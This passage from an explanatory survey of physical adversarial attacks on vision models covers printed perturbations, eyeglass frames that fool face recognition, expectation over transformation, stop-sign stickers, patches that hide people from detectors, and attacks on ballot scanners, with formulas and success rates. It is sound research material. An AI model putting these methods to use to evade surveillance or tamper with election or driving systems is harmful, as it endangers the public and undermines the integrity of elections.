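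| Least likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% | 82.1% |

At ε = 16, the least-likely-class attack was by far the strongest of the three when the classifier was given the image files directly, and FGSM was the weakest. The order reversed when the classifier was given photographs of the printed images. FGSM still caused errors on almost two thirds of the photographs, while the least-likely-class attack lowered accuracy by only 11 points compared with clean photographs. At ε = 4, the same attack lowered accuracy by only one point.

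The comparison with clean photographs is necessary because printing and photographing cause some errors without an attack. The destruction rate does not exclude these errors, so it counts an attack as surviving even if the model would also have misclassified a photograph of the clean image. For the least-likely-class attack, it also counts any wrong label as survival, although the attacker wanted a particular one. The samples are also small. The 12.5% for FGSM is based on roughly 50 images, because the calculation includes only attacks that succeeded digitally.

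Kurakin and colleagues suggest that FGSM perturbations survived better because they are cruder. An iterative attack keeps adjusting pixels in response to one another and may change some by less than the limit allows. The resulting perturbation depends on exact combinations of pixel values, which blur and resampling destroy.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Kurakin and colleagues selected images on which the digital attack had already succeeded and the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8. An attacker might well choose such images, expecting them to tolerate some distortion. The destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for FGSM at ε = 16, but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative method. With the iterative method, high confidence on the digital image apparently reflected fine adjustments that the camera could not preserve.

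They also applied single transformations by computer to 1,000 images attacked at ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative examples and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods, but none destroyed every example. FGSM examples were again the most robust.

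The attacks in these experiments were white-box. To demonstrate transfer, Kurakin and colleagues also tested some prints on a phone app that ran a different model. The app mislabelled a print of a washing machine, but they did not measure a success rate.

Kurakin and colleagues tested under mild conditions, photographing flat prints in normal indoor light with a phone pointed roughly straight at the page. Holding the phone by hand introduced some variation, but they did not systematically vary angle, distance or lighting, and they did not test a moving camera. The QR codes also gave the model neatly aligned crops, which an attacker on a street cannot count on. The results therefore show that some unadapted perturbations survive being printed and photographed, but not how far away or from what angle they still work. Later attackers reduced the loss of effectiveness by simulating the imaging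 chain while computing the perturbation.

### Recent measurements

The largest recent tests come from research on ballots, where a classifier determines whether a voter has filled in a bubble. The attacker controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to empty bubbles so the classifier labels them as filled. Scanning a flat sheet is among the most favourable physical conditions for a printed perturbation.

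Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples made with white-box attacks. The table shows the accuracy of four classifiers under two of these attacks. The max-norm attack changes each pixel by at most 16 levels, while the ℓ1 attack limits the sum of all changes and can concentrate them on fewer pixels. Six election-security experts reviewed printed examples and judged by majority vote that noise of these sizes was imperceptible.

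| Classifier | Max norm, file | Max norm, scan | ℓ1, file | ℓ1, scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model (SVM) | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Half of the bubbles were empty and half filled, so an accuracy of 50% often means that the attack changed every empty bubble to "filled" but failed on all the filled ones. Against two of the classifiers, the max-norm attack succeeded completely in digital form and failed completely once printed. For CaiT, a larger transformer network, printing made almost no difference. Digital results were therefore a poor guide to printed results. Kamal and colleagues also compared the printed noise with the digital noise and found no link between how closely the two matched and whether the attack succeeded.

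Printing may not account for the whole gap, because the scans passed through a denoising network before they reached the classifier and the digital images did not. Mahmood and colleagues, who used a similar arrangement, computed their attacks without accounting for the denoiser. Their max-norm attack at 16 levels reduced accuracy on empty bubbles to zero for all six classifiers when the images stayed digital. On scans, accuracy was 13.6% for CaiT, 84.4% for a second transformer and 100% for VGG-16. They point out that even a 5% success rate could change the outcome of some close elections.

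Black-box attacks lost more of their effect than white-box attacks after printing and scanning. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested Square Attack, which repaints random squares of an image and keeps the changes that lower the model's score for the correct class. Under this attack, ResNet-20's accuracy was 0.4% on digital files and 100% on scans. CaiT's accuracy rose from 50.0% on files to 89.6% on scans, while under the white-box max-norm attack it rose by 4 points.

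Acharya and colleagues computed attacks for their digital test on a surrogate trained on files, and attacks for their physical test on one trained on printed and scanned images. Some ℓ1 attacks appeared stronger in print, and ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 93.8% on files to 60.4% on scans. This gain may come from the better-matched surrogate, so it is not evidence that printing strengthens a perturbation.

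Fine traces other than adversarial noise disappear in the same way. *Printed and Scanned* examined detectors of face morphs, which are passport-style portraits blended from two people. Their performance collapsed once the portraits had been printed and scanned. Scanning resolution made little difference, which suggests that a finer scan does not recover detail lost in printing.

Tests with a camera at a distance are rarer and smaller. Shrestha and colleagues designed decals for vehicle roofs to fool models that analyse aerial images. They printed the decals at a reduced scale, stuck them on die-cast model cars and photographed these from a proportionally shorter distance, so the decals' size in pixels stayed the same. The printer's dots did not shrink with the decals, so the small decals may have lost more detail than full-size ones would. None of the attempts succeeded, but there were so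 few that the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%. The rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the test cannot show whether printing weakened the attack.

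## Optimising a perturbation to survive in the physical world

Kurakin and colleagues computed their perturbations for image files and printed them unchanged. An attacker who expects a perturbation to be printed and photographed before it reaches the model can account for both steps when computing it. They can restrict the perturbation to surfaces they can reach, favour colours and shapes that survive printing, and optimise for many views of the object instead of a single picture. With their own printer and camera, they can also measure how these devices distort each version of the pattern.

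### Masks, printable colours and smooth patterns

An attacker with stickers can change a road sign but not the sky behind it. Attackers represent this limit with a *mask*, a grid M of the same size as the image, with a 1 at each pixel they can change and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the perturbation δ by M, pixel by pixel, sets δ to zero outside the permitted region. Attackers who use a mask often drop the bound ε and allow any colour inside the region.

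Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, first tried to fool face-recognition systems with digital perturbations of the whole face. These succeeded in every attempt with an average change of 1.7 levels per pixel, but printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels. They then used the front of a pair of eyeglass frames as their mask. The frames covered only about 6.5% of the image, but the attack could recolour them completely.

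They also added two penalties to the loss that the attack minimises. One is the *non-printability score* (NPS), which is high for colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For a pixel of colour p̂ it is

NPS(p̂) = ∏ |p̂ − p|, multiplied over every colour p in P

where P is the set of printable colours and |p̂ − p| is the distance between two colours, with each channel running from 0 to 1. A pattern's score is the sum over its pixels. Suppose a printer can make only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8. A pixel of 0.8 scores 0.6 × 0 = 0, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and pure white scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The optimiser lowers the penalty by moving pixels towards one of the two printable greys.

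To find P, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette of evenly spaced colours and photographed it. The photograph contained at least 10,000 colours, too many for a quick calculation, so they reduced them to 30 representative colours.

A printer may also reproduce a red as a different shade from the one in the file. Sharif and colleagues recorded these errors in a colour map. Before printing the finished pattern, they replaced each colour with the one whose printed result would be closest to it. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, models the colour shift with a small neural network trained on a digital colour board and a photograph of its print. The network runs during the optimisation, so the attacker optimises the patch for the colours the camera is likely to record.

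The other penalty, *total variation* (TV), measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(δ) = Σ √( (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² ), summed over all pixels i, j

In a fine checkerboard of +4 and −4, each pixel differs by 8 from the next one in either direction and adds √(64 + 64), or about 11.3, to the total variation penalty. A uniform block of +4 adds nothing except along its edges. The penalty therefore favours coarse shapes, which best survive blurring and shrinking. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced total variation as a loss before Sharif and colleagues applied it to attacks.

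To impersonate a person c, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

Σ J(f(x + δ), c) + κ₁ · TV(δ) + κ₂ · NPS(δ), with the sum taken over all photographs x in X

Here f is the recogniser, J its loss for the target person, and X a set of photographs of the attacker. Using many photographs keeps the pattern from depending on one pose or expression. At each step Sharif and colleagues also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses shift when someone wears them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how heavily roughness and unprintable colours are penalised. They used 0.15 and 0.25, which worked, but a run of 300 steps took about 4.4 hours on a laptop, which ruled out a broad search for better values.

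### Results with the eyeglass frames

Three of the researchers printed the frames on glossy photo paper for about 22 cents a pair, stuck them to real glasses and wore them. They attacked two recognisers, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. *Dodging* succeeds if the recogniser identifies the wearer as anyone else, and impersonation only if it identifies the wearer as the chosen target. Each photograph counts as one attempt. The last column uses a stricter rule, which accepts an identification only if its probability exceeds 0.85 for the 10-person recogniser or 0.90 for the 143-person one.

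| Recogniser | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success of impersonation depended heavily on who wore the glasses and whom they were impersonating. Wearer C needed larger frames, covering 10% of the image, against the smaller recogniser, because none of his photographs in the dodging test fooled it with the standard frames. He was the only person in its training data who wore glasses, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him.

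The attack was tested under easy conditions. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression, and the attackers had full access to both models. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) notes that the frames were later ineffective against state-of-the-art recognisers. The penalties are still in use. *AdvScene* (2026) lists masks, total variation and the non-printability score among the common tools for physical attacks, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) gives the non-printability score a fixed weight based on earlier work.

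### Expectation over transformation

Small random shifts of the frames prepare a pattern for a slipping pair of glasses, but not for a camera that may be anywhere around the object. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, generalised the idea as *expectation over transformation* (EOT). The attacker chooses a range of viewing conditions and optimises the pattern for its average effect over them. In the targeted version he maximises

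E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where x is the original image or surface, x′ the altered one and y* the target class. Each transformation t simulates one set of conditions, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness. The symbol E stands for the average over transformations drawn at random from the chosen range. The first term rewards a high probability for the target class. In the second, d measures how different the original and altered versions look after the same transformation, and λ sets how much weight that difference carries.

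The attacker cannot calculate the average over every possible view, so he estimates it from a sample:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current pattern.
3. Run the model on each result and use backpropagation to find how the objective changes with each value in the pattern.
4. Average these gradients and move the pattern a small step in the direction that improves the objective.
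5. Draw a new batch and repeat.

In step 3, the gradient has to be backpropagated through the transformation as well as the model. This is simple for rotation, scaling and brightness changes because they have the form t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A determines how much each original pixel contributes to each new one. If g is the gradient at the transformed image, the gradient at the pattern is Aᵀg, which passes the gradient at each new pixel back to the original pixels that contributed to it.

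Averaging the gradients also removes details that work from only one view. Suppose raising a certain pixel helps the attack in one position but hurts it after a shift of one pixel. The two gradients have opposite signs and largely cancel, so the pixel hardly changes. A broad patch of colour still covers most of the same area after the shift, so its gradients are more likely to have the same sign.

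### A worked case with three viewpoints

Say an attacker is choosing between two patterns and wants the attack to work from three viewpoints. The *margin* is the model's score for the target class minus its highest score for any other class, so the attack works from a viewpoint when the margin there is positive. Pattern A has margins of +5, −1 and −2, an average of 0.67. Pattern B has margins of +1, +1 and +0.5, an average of 0.83. An attacker who maximises the average margin picks B, which works from all three viewpoints.

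If A's first margin rises to +6, its average becomes 1.00 and the same rule picks A, although A still works from only one viewpoint. In the average, the extra point on a view that already succeeded outweighs two failures.

Athalye and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the logarithm of the target's probability. With two classes, a margin m gives the target a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which the attacker minimises. Raising a margin from +5 to +6 barely changes the loss because the probability is already above 99%.

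| Pattern | Margins | Average margin | Working views | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5, −1, −2 | 0.67 | 1 of 3 | 1.15 |
| A, stronger first view | +6, −1, −2 | 1.00 | 1 of 3 | 1.15 |
| B | +1, +1, +0.5 | 0.83 | 3 of 3 | 0.37 |
| C | +5, +5, −0.1 | 3.30 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The logarithm keeps B ahead of both versions of A. Pattern C beats B on either measure but fails from the third viewpoint, so a good average does not guarantee success from every view. An attacker who needs every view to work has to check each one separately or optimise for the worst one.

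### The 3D-printed turtle

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour the surfaces of solid objects. Their transformations rendered an object as a camera would see it from a random angle, against a random background. For any one pose, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of pixels from the surface pattern plus a constant, so the form Ax + b still applies, but the renderer recomputes A and b for each new pose. To save time, they reused some views from one step to the next, replacing at least 8 of the 40 in each batch.

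They first tested the method in simulation against Inception v3. For 1,000 flat images, each with a random target class, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of the simulated views on average. For 200 combinations of a 3D object and a target, the average was 83.4%, with much more variation between cases.

The physical test used a turtle and a baseball made on a commercial colour 3D printer. The simulated conditions included any rotation, brightness from half to double, camera noise, and errors of up to 30% in each colour channel. The simulated colour errors replaced the colour map that Sharif and colleagues had used. A map works only if the printer makes the same error each time, and this printer's colours varied from one print to the next.

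Athalye and colleagues then walked around each object and took 100 photographs. Each photograph counts as one attempt:

| Object | Target | Labelled as target | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it did not label an altered print as the target class, it often chose a class related to the target, such as a revolver for the turtle or coffee for the baseball.

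This was strong evidence that an adversarial object can work from many sides, although it came from only two objects and one classifier. The simulated distances also covered a narrow range, with the farthest camera only 20% farther away than the nearest. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. Widening the range of conditions generally requires a larger, more visible perturbation.

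Attackers still choose such ranges by hand. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), an attack on traffic signs, simulates rotations of up to 15° either way, scaling by 0.9 to 1.1 and brightness changes of up to 20%.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, doubted that simulated transformations capture everything a camera does. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), mixes simulated changes with real photographs of the target sign taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light. The attacker minimises

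λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

The first term limits the size of the perturbation inside the mask, and the second is the non-printability score. In the third, each xᵢ is a photograph or a simulated variant of one, and Tᵢ fits the perturbation to the sign in that picture. If the sign appears tilted, Tᵢ tilts the stickers by the same amount.

Eykholt and colleagues designed the stickers in two stages. They first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised the total size of all changes, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves the rest where the classifier is most vulnerable. They then used a mask to confine the perturbation to those places and computed its final version. One mask was shaped like graffiti, and another consisted of black and white rectangles that could pass for street art.

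They attacked two small classifiers they had trained, one on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. In the laboratory test, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away and at angles of up to 60°. In the road test, they drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour while filming with a smartphone, and classified every tenth frame. Each position or frame counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the classifier labelled the sign as the chosen speed limit. They counted only views from which the classifier recognised the clean sign.

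| Perturbation | Classifier | Laboratory positions | Road-test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American | 66.7% | – |
| Art stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Art stickers | German | 80.0% | 87.5% |

Some of these attacks succeeded only by a narrow margin. From 5 feet and 45°, the American classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The graffiti stickers failed in 5 of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet of the sign.

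Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each picture to the sign by hand to match the images used in the optimisation, a step that would not happen in a car. When they varied the crop at random, the art stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still gave the sign some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, and any such error could be dangerous on a road.

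The published success rates for the original stop-sign stickers apply to classifiers that receive a cropped sign, whereas an object detector has to find the sign in a larger image. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), another research group tried the stickers on the leading detectors of the time and found that they did not work. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of RP2 did fool the YOLO detector.

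Athalye and colleagues objected that RP2 requires many photographs for every new object and does not clearly extend to three-dimensional objects, where a change to the surface does not map simply onto a change in the picture. Real photographs capture effects that a simulation omits, but RP2 adds the stickers to those photographs by computer, so the optimisation never includes a picture of the printed stickers.

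### The straight-through estimator

An attacker could print the pattern at every step and photograph the result instead of guessing how it will look, but this would not provide the gradient. Backpropagation needs a formula for how each recorded pixel changes with each pixel in the file, and real printing and photography do not come with one.

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) got around this with a *straight-through estimator*. In the forward pass, which computes the model's output and loss, they used real photographs of printed images. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, they treated the printer and camera as the identity function, as if each pixel of the file had reached the model unchanged.

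Write d(x + δ) for the photograph of the printed image. The model's input then equals

(x + δ) + C, where C = d(x + δ) − (x + δ)

The two copies of x + δ cancel, so the model receives exactly the photograph. During backpropagation the software treats C as a constant, so the gradient of each photograph pixel with respect to the matching file pixel is 1.

Suppose a pixel has the value 120 in the file and 131 in the photograph, so C is 11. If making this pixel brighter in the photograph would raise the loss, the attacker raises its value in the file to 121 and prints the image again. He assumes only that a brighter pixel in the file gives a brighter pixel in the photograph, and he measures the new value of C instead of predicting it.

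The sign of the estimated gradient may be wrong, although Xu and colleagues claim it is always right. Blur makes each recorded pixel depend on several file pixels, so the best direction for the group may differ from the estimate for one of them. They acknowledge that even a slightly misaligned crop breaks the assumption, because it assigns gradients to the wrong pixels.

Their test used six ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier, an office laser printer and a hand-held iPhone. One run of PGD took 12 steps and 13 printed sheets, including one for the random starting point. The table gives the number of images the model labelled correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

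| ε (levels) | Ordinary PGD, files | Ordinary PGD, photos of prints | PGD with estimator, files | PGD with estimator, photos of prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 8 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 16 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

At ε = 4, ordinary PGD fooled the model on all six digital files, but the model classified three of the images correctly after they were printed. With the estimator, the attack fooled the model on every printed image but on only three of the files. The perturbation was fitted to the distortions of the printer and camera, and lost much of its effect without them.

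The result suggests that a physical attack need not be conspicuous, but it comes from only six images. The model misclassified one of them even without an attack, both as a file and in print, so the estimator's advantage at ε = 4 amounts to three images. The attacker also used the same printer and camera throughout, and Xu and colleagues did not test the perturbations with a different phone. This matters because few attackers can take practice shots with the victim's camera.

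Xu and colleagues also made faint patches for street scenes, but tested them only in CARLA, a driving simulator. The forward pass used CARLA's full graphics, while the backward pass used a simple perspective transformation to map each patch pixel to its place in the picture. They measured the effect with AP50, a detection accuracy score that counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one sufficiently. Over 20 scenes, patches limited to 8 levels reduced the score from 43.3% to 4.2%. No one printed these patches or photographed them on a street, although the paper's title refers to the physical world. Combining the method with EOT could make such patches tolerate changing conditions, but Xu and colleagues leave this to future work.

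### Patches made of colour clusters

Total variation discourages fine detail but does not prevent it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) imposes coarse structure directly. At each step, the SLIC algorithm groups nearby pixels of similar colour into clusters, and every pixel takes the average colour of its cluster. A distant camera mixes neighbouring pixels, so a patch made of uniform areas loses less detail.

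Earlier attackers fixed the clusters before optimisation began. Bagley and colleagues let the clusters change shape with the patch, which requires a gradient through the clustering. They derived this gradient by assuming that a tiny change in colour does not move a pixel into another cluster. Each pixel then receives the average of the gradients in its cluster. After the update, SLIC groups the pixels again, so the boundaries can move.

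The patches aim to hide a person from YOLOv2, an old object detector that Bagley and colleagues chose for comparison with earlier attacks. In the digital test, the detector's own detections without a patch served as the correct answers, so its average precision, another accuracy score, was 100% without a patch. It was 92.2% with a patch of random noise, 25.0% with a well-known earlier patch, and 22.2% and 16.3% with two clustered patches. Clustering a patch only after the optimisation gave 30.6%, so clustering helped only when the optimisation took it into account.

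The smaller of these differences may not mean much. When Bagley and colleagues remade the earlier patch without the non-printability score, the attack became weaker, with the detector's precision at 44.6%. Removing a limit on colours should not weaken a digital attack, so such a large change suggests that results vary considerably between optimisation runs.

For the physical test, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so they could change the patch without moving anything else. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away and from up to 45° to either side. The clustered patches lowered the detector's confidence more than the earlier patch did in most positions, but the results jumped suddenly between neighbouring distances. Because the patches were not printed, the test does not measure how well they survive printing.

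With real people, both the clustered patch and the earlier one usually failed when the person turned or moved the patch. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests of their patches on detectors other than the one they had optimised against, but judged the results too poor to report.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) argues that better simulation of light and cameras has largely solved physical robustness for patterns that cover whole vehicles, and that transfer between models is now the main obstacle. The failed transfer tests by Bagley and colleagues are consistent with the second claim. Their trials with real people show that physical robustness remains a problem for a flat patch on a moving body, even when the attacker has full access to the model.

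## Synthetic patterns that do not occur in nature

The clustered patches that Bagley and colleagues optimised look like blotches of colour, and few ordinary photographs contain anything like them. They are *synthetic patterns*, meaning patterns found by optimisation or design that the model's training data would not contain. Such a pattern can be faint or conspicuous and can fill all or part of an image. Training corrects a model's mistakes on its training images but does not directly constrain its output on images very different from them.

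### Fooling images

An attacker can create an adversarial image without starting from a photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images from random starting points until a classifier assigned them to a class with near certainty, even though people could not recognise anything in them. They called these *fooling images*. They attacked AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, and LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits.

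An evolutionary algorithm generated the images. For each class, it stores the image to which the classifier has so far given the highest probability. It repeatedly picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image scores higher than the stored one for any class, it replaces that image. The algorithm needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so a black-box attacker who can make many queries could use it too.

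Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the first, each pixel mutates separately, and the results look like television static. In the second, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, and mutations change that network. These images have symmetry and repeated shapes. The table gives the median probability that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

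| Classifier | Representation | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Function of coordinates | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Function of coordinates | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Even when an evolutionary algorithm changed each pixel separately, it found images that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A classifier of this kind has no "none of these" option, so it has to give static some label, but this does not explain the high confidence.

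In the images with repeated shapes, a person who knows the label can often see the connection to it. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements, AlexNet's confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been increasing it.

Many of the images received the same label from more than one network. Two copies of the ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved on either one. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about a fifth.

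### Universal perturbations

FGSM and PGD compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes the label of most images. It must meet two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here k(x) is the label that the classifier gives image x, and P is the probability over natural images. ξ limits the size of the perturbation, and δ is the largest share of images on which the perturbation may leave the label unchanged. If δ = 0.2, the label must change on at least 80% of images.

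The algorithm starts with v = 0 and works through a set of photographs. If v already changes a photograph's label, the algorithm moves on to the next. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would push the photograph over the decision boundary, adds it to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes enough labels.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the perturbation v from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 others. They limited the change to any pixel value to 10 levels. The perturbation changed the labels of 77.8% of photographs on VGG-19 and 93.7% on VGG-F, and the rates for four other networks fell between these. The rates include photographs that the network had already mislabelled.

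With only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each ImageNet class, the algorithm produced a perturbation that changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images. The perturbations also transferred between networks. The one made for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on the five other networks, and the one made for GoogLeNet changed between 39.2% and 46.2%.

### Patches

A universal perturbation touches every pixel, which suits a digital attack but not a physical one. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, confined the pattern to one region and let it take any colours there. The attacker looks for the patch p that maximises

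E[ log P( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

where ŷ is the target class and A pastes the patch into photograph x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation. This is expectation over transformation with the average extended to random photographs and positions. The attacker therefore needs no knowledge of the scene in which the patch will appear, and anyone can print a finished patch from the internet.

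Brown and colleagues optimised a "toaster" patch on five ImageNet classifiers at once. They tested each patch size on 400 photographs, placing the patch at random, and used a picture of a real toaster as a control. The patch was far more effective than the picture, and it kept much of its effect when they made it resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign.

"Adversarial Patch" provides less evidence for physical attacks than for digital ones. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also caused a phone app it was not optimised for to mislabel some scenes, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The patch was not restricted to printable colours, which may have weakened it.

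In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) tried to make a patch that hides a person from an object detector. People differ in shape, clothing and pose, and so vary far more than stop signs. The researchers therefore optimised the patch over many photographs of different people. The detector they attacked, YOLOv2, gives each candidate box a score for each class and an *objectness* score, which is the probability that the box contains any object. They tried lowering the objectness score, the "person" score, and the product of the two, with penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns.

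They tested the patches digitally on a set of pedestrian photographs. Recall is the share of YOLOv2's patch-free detections that it still made.

| Patch on the person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.31% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.46% |

The noise patch shows how much of the loss comes from covering part of the body rather than from the pattern. Covering accounts for about 13 points, and the best patch caused a further loss of 61 points.

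Thys and colleagues also printed a patch on cardboard about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it. They report that it worked quite well but had to be in the right position on the body. They don't give a count of how often it worked. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design.

### Do nearly linear models explain the patterns?

The linear model with 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.1 also yields a fooling image. Suppose a plain grey picture scores 0, a probability of 50%. Changing each input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score to 10 and the probability to 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 99.995%, but the picture still looks grey. Larger changes would raise the score further, because nothing in a linear model lowers the confidence as an input moves away from the training data.

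Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that a classifier learns to divide the whole space of possible images among its classes, so the region for "lion" may be far larger than the part containing pictures of lions. The classifier gives high confidence to an image deep inside that region even if it looks nothing like a lion. They suggest that a model that also estimates how probable an image is could give such images lower confidence, but the generative models of the time could not handle ImageNet.

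In a linear model with two classes, the direction that changes the score fastest is the same at every image, so one universal perturbation suits them all. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how far this holds for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, by computing the shortest path from each of many photographs to the decision boundary. Most of these paths lay close to a small subspace of the input space, which has more than 100,000 dimensions. The paths were therefore more alike than unrelated paths, which would have spread over all of those dimensions, but less alike than in a linear network, where they would all have run along one line.

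They then compared perturbations of equal Euclidean length. A random one changed 10% of labels, a random one from the 100 most important directions changed 38%, and the universal perturbation changed 85%. Different images therefore share weak directions considerably, though not completely. The linear explanation accounts well for this sharing and for the high confidence, but not for why a search for "baseball" produces red stitching.

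### Stronger evidence than the real object

Brown and colleagues explain why their patch works by pointing to the classifier's task. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item. The patch supplies more evidence for the label "toaster" than any real toaster would.

Suppose a classifier, shown a banana on a table, scores "banana" at 8 and "toaster" at 2. If these are the only classes, the probability of "banana" is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%. A patch that raises the "toaster" score to 13 makes the probability of "toaster" 99.3%, even though the banana is still in full view and "banana" still scores 8. This explanation is consistent with the weak performance of the toaster photograph and the effect of repeated elements in fooling images.

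Because an object detector can label several objects in one image, Brown and colleagues expected it to label a toaster patch as a toaster and still find everything else. However, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch that an attacker can place anywhere in an image to make a detector miss every object. It reports that patches trained on YOLO lowered the detector's mean average precision, a measure of accuracy over all classes, from 65.70% to 0.02%. Salience alone does not explain this drop, but the drop does not refute the expectation about toaster patches, because the attackers optimised for a different result.

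Thys and colleagues made one patch by minimizing the product of the objectness and class scores. It resembled a teddy bear, a class that YOLOv2 detects, and the teddy bear class seemed to override the person class. Their most effective patch suppressed the objectness score and resembled no particular class. It worked by removing the signs of an object, whereas the toaster patch adds signs of a different object.

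### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial perturbations alter real patterns in photographs. These patterns are too faint for people to notice, but they help to predict the correct label. Because training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, the classifier learns them along with features people recognize, such as ears and tails.

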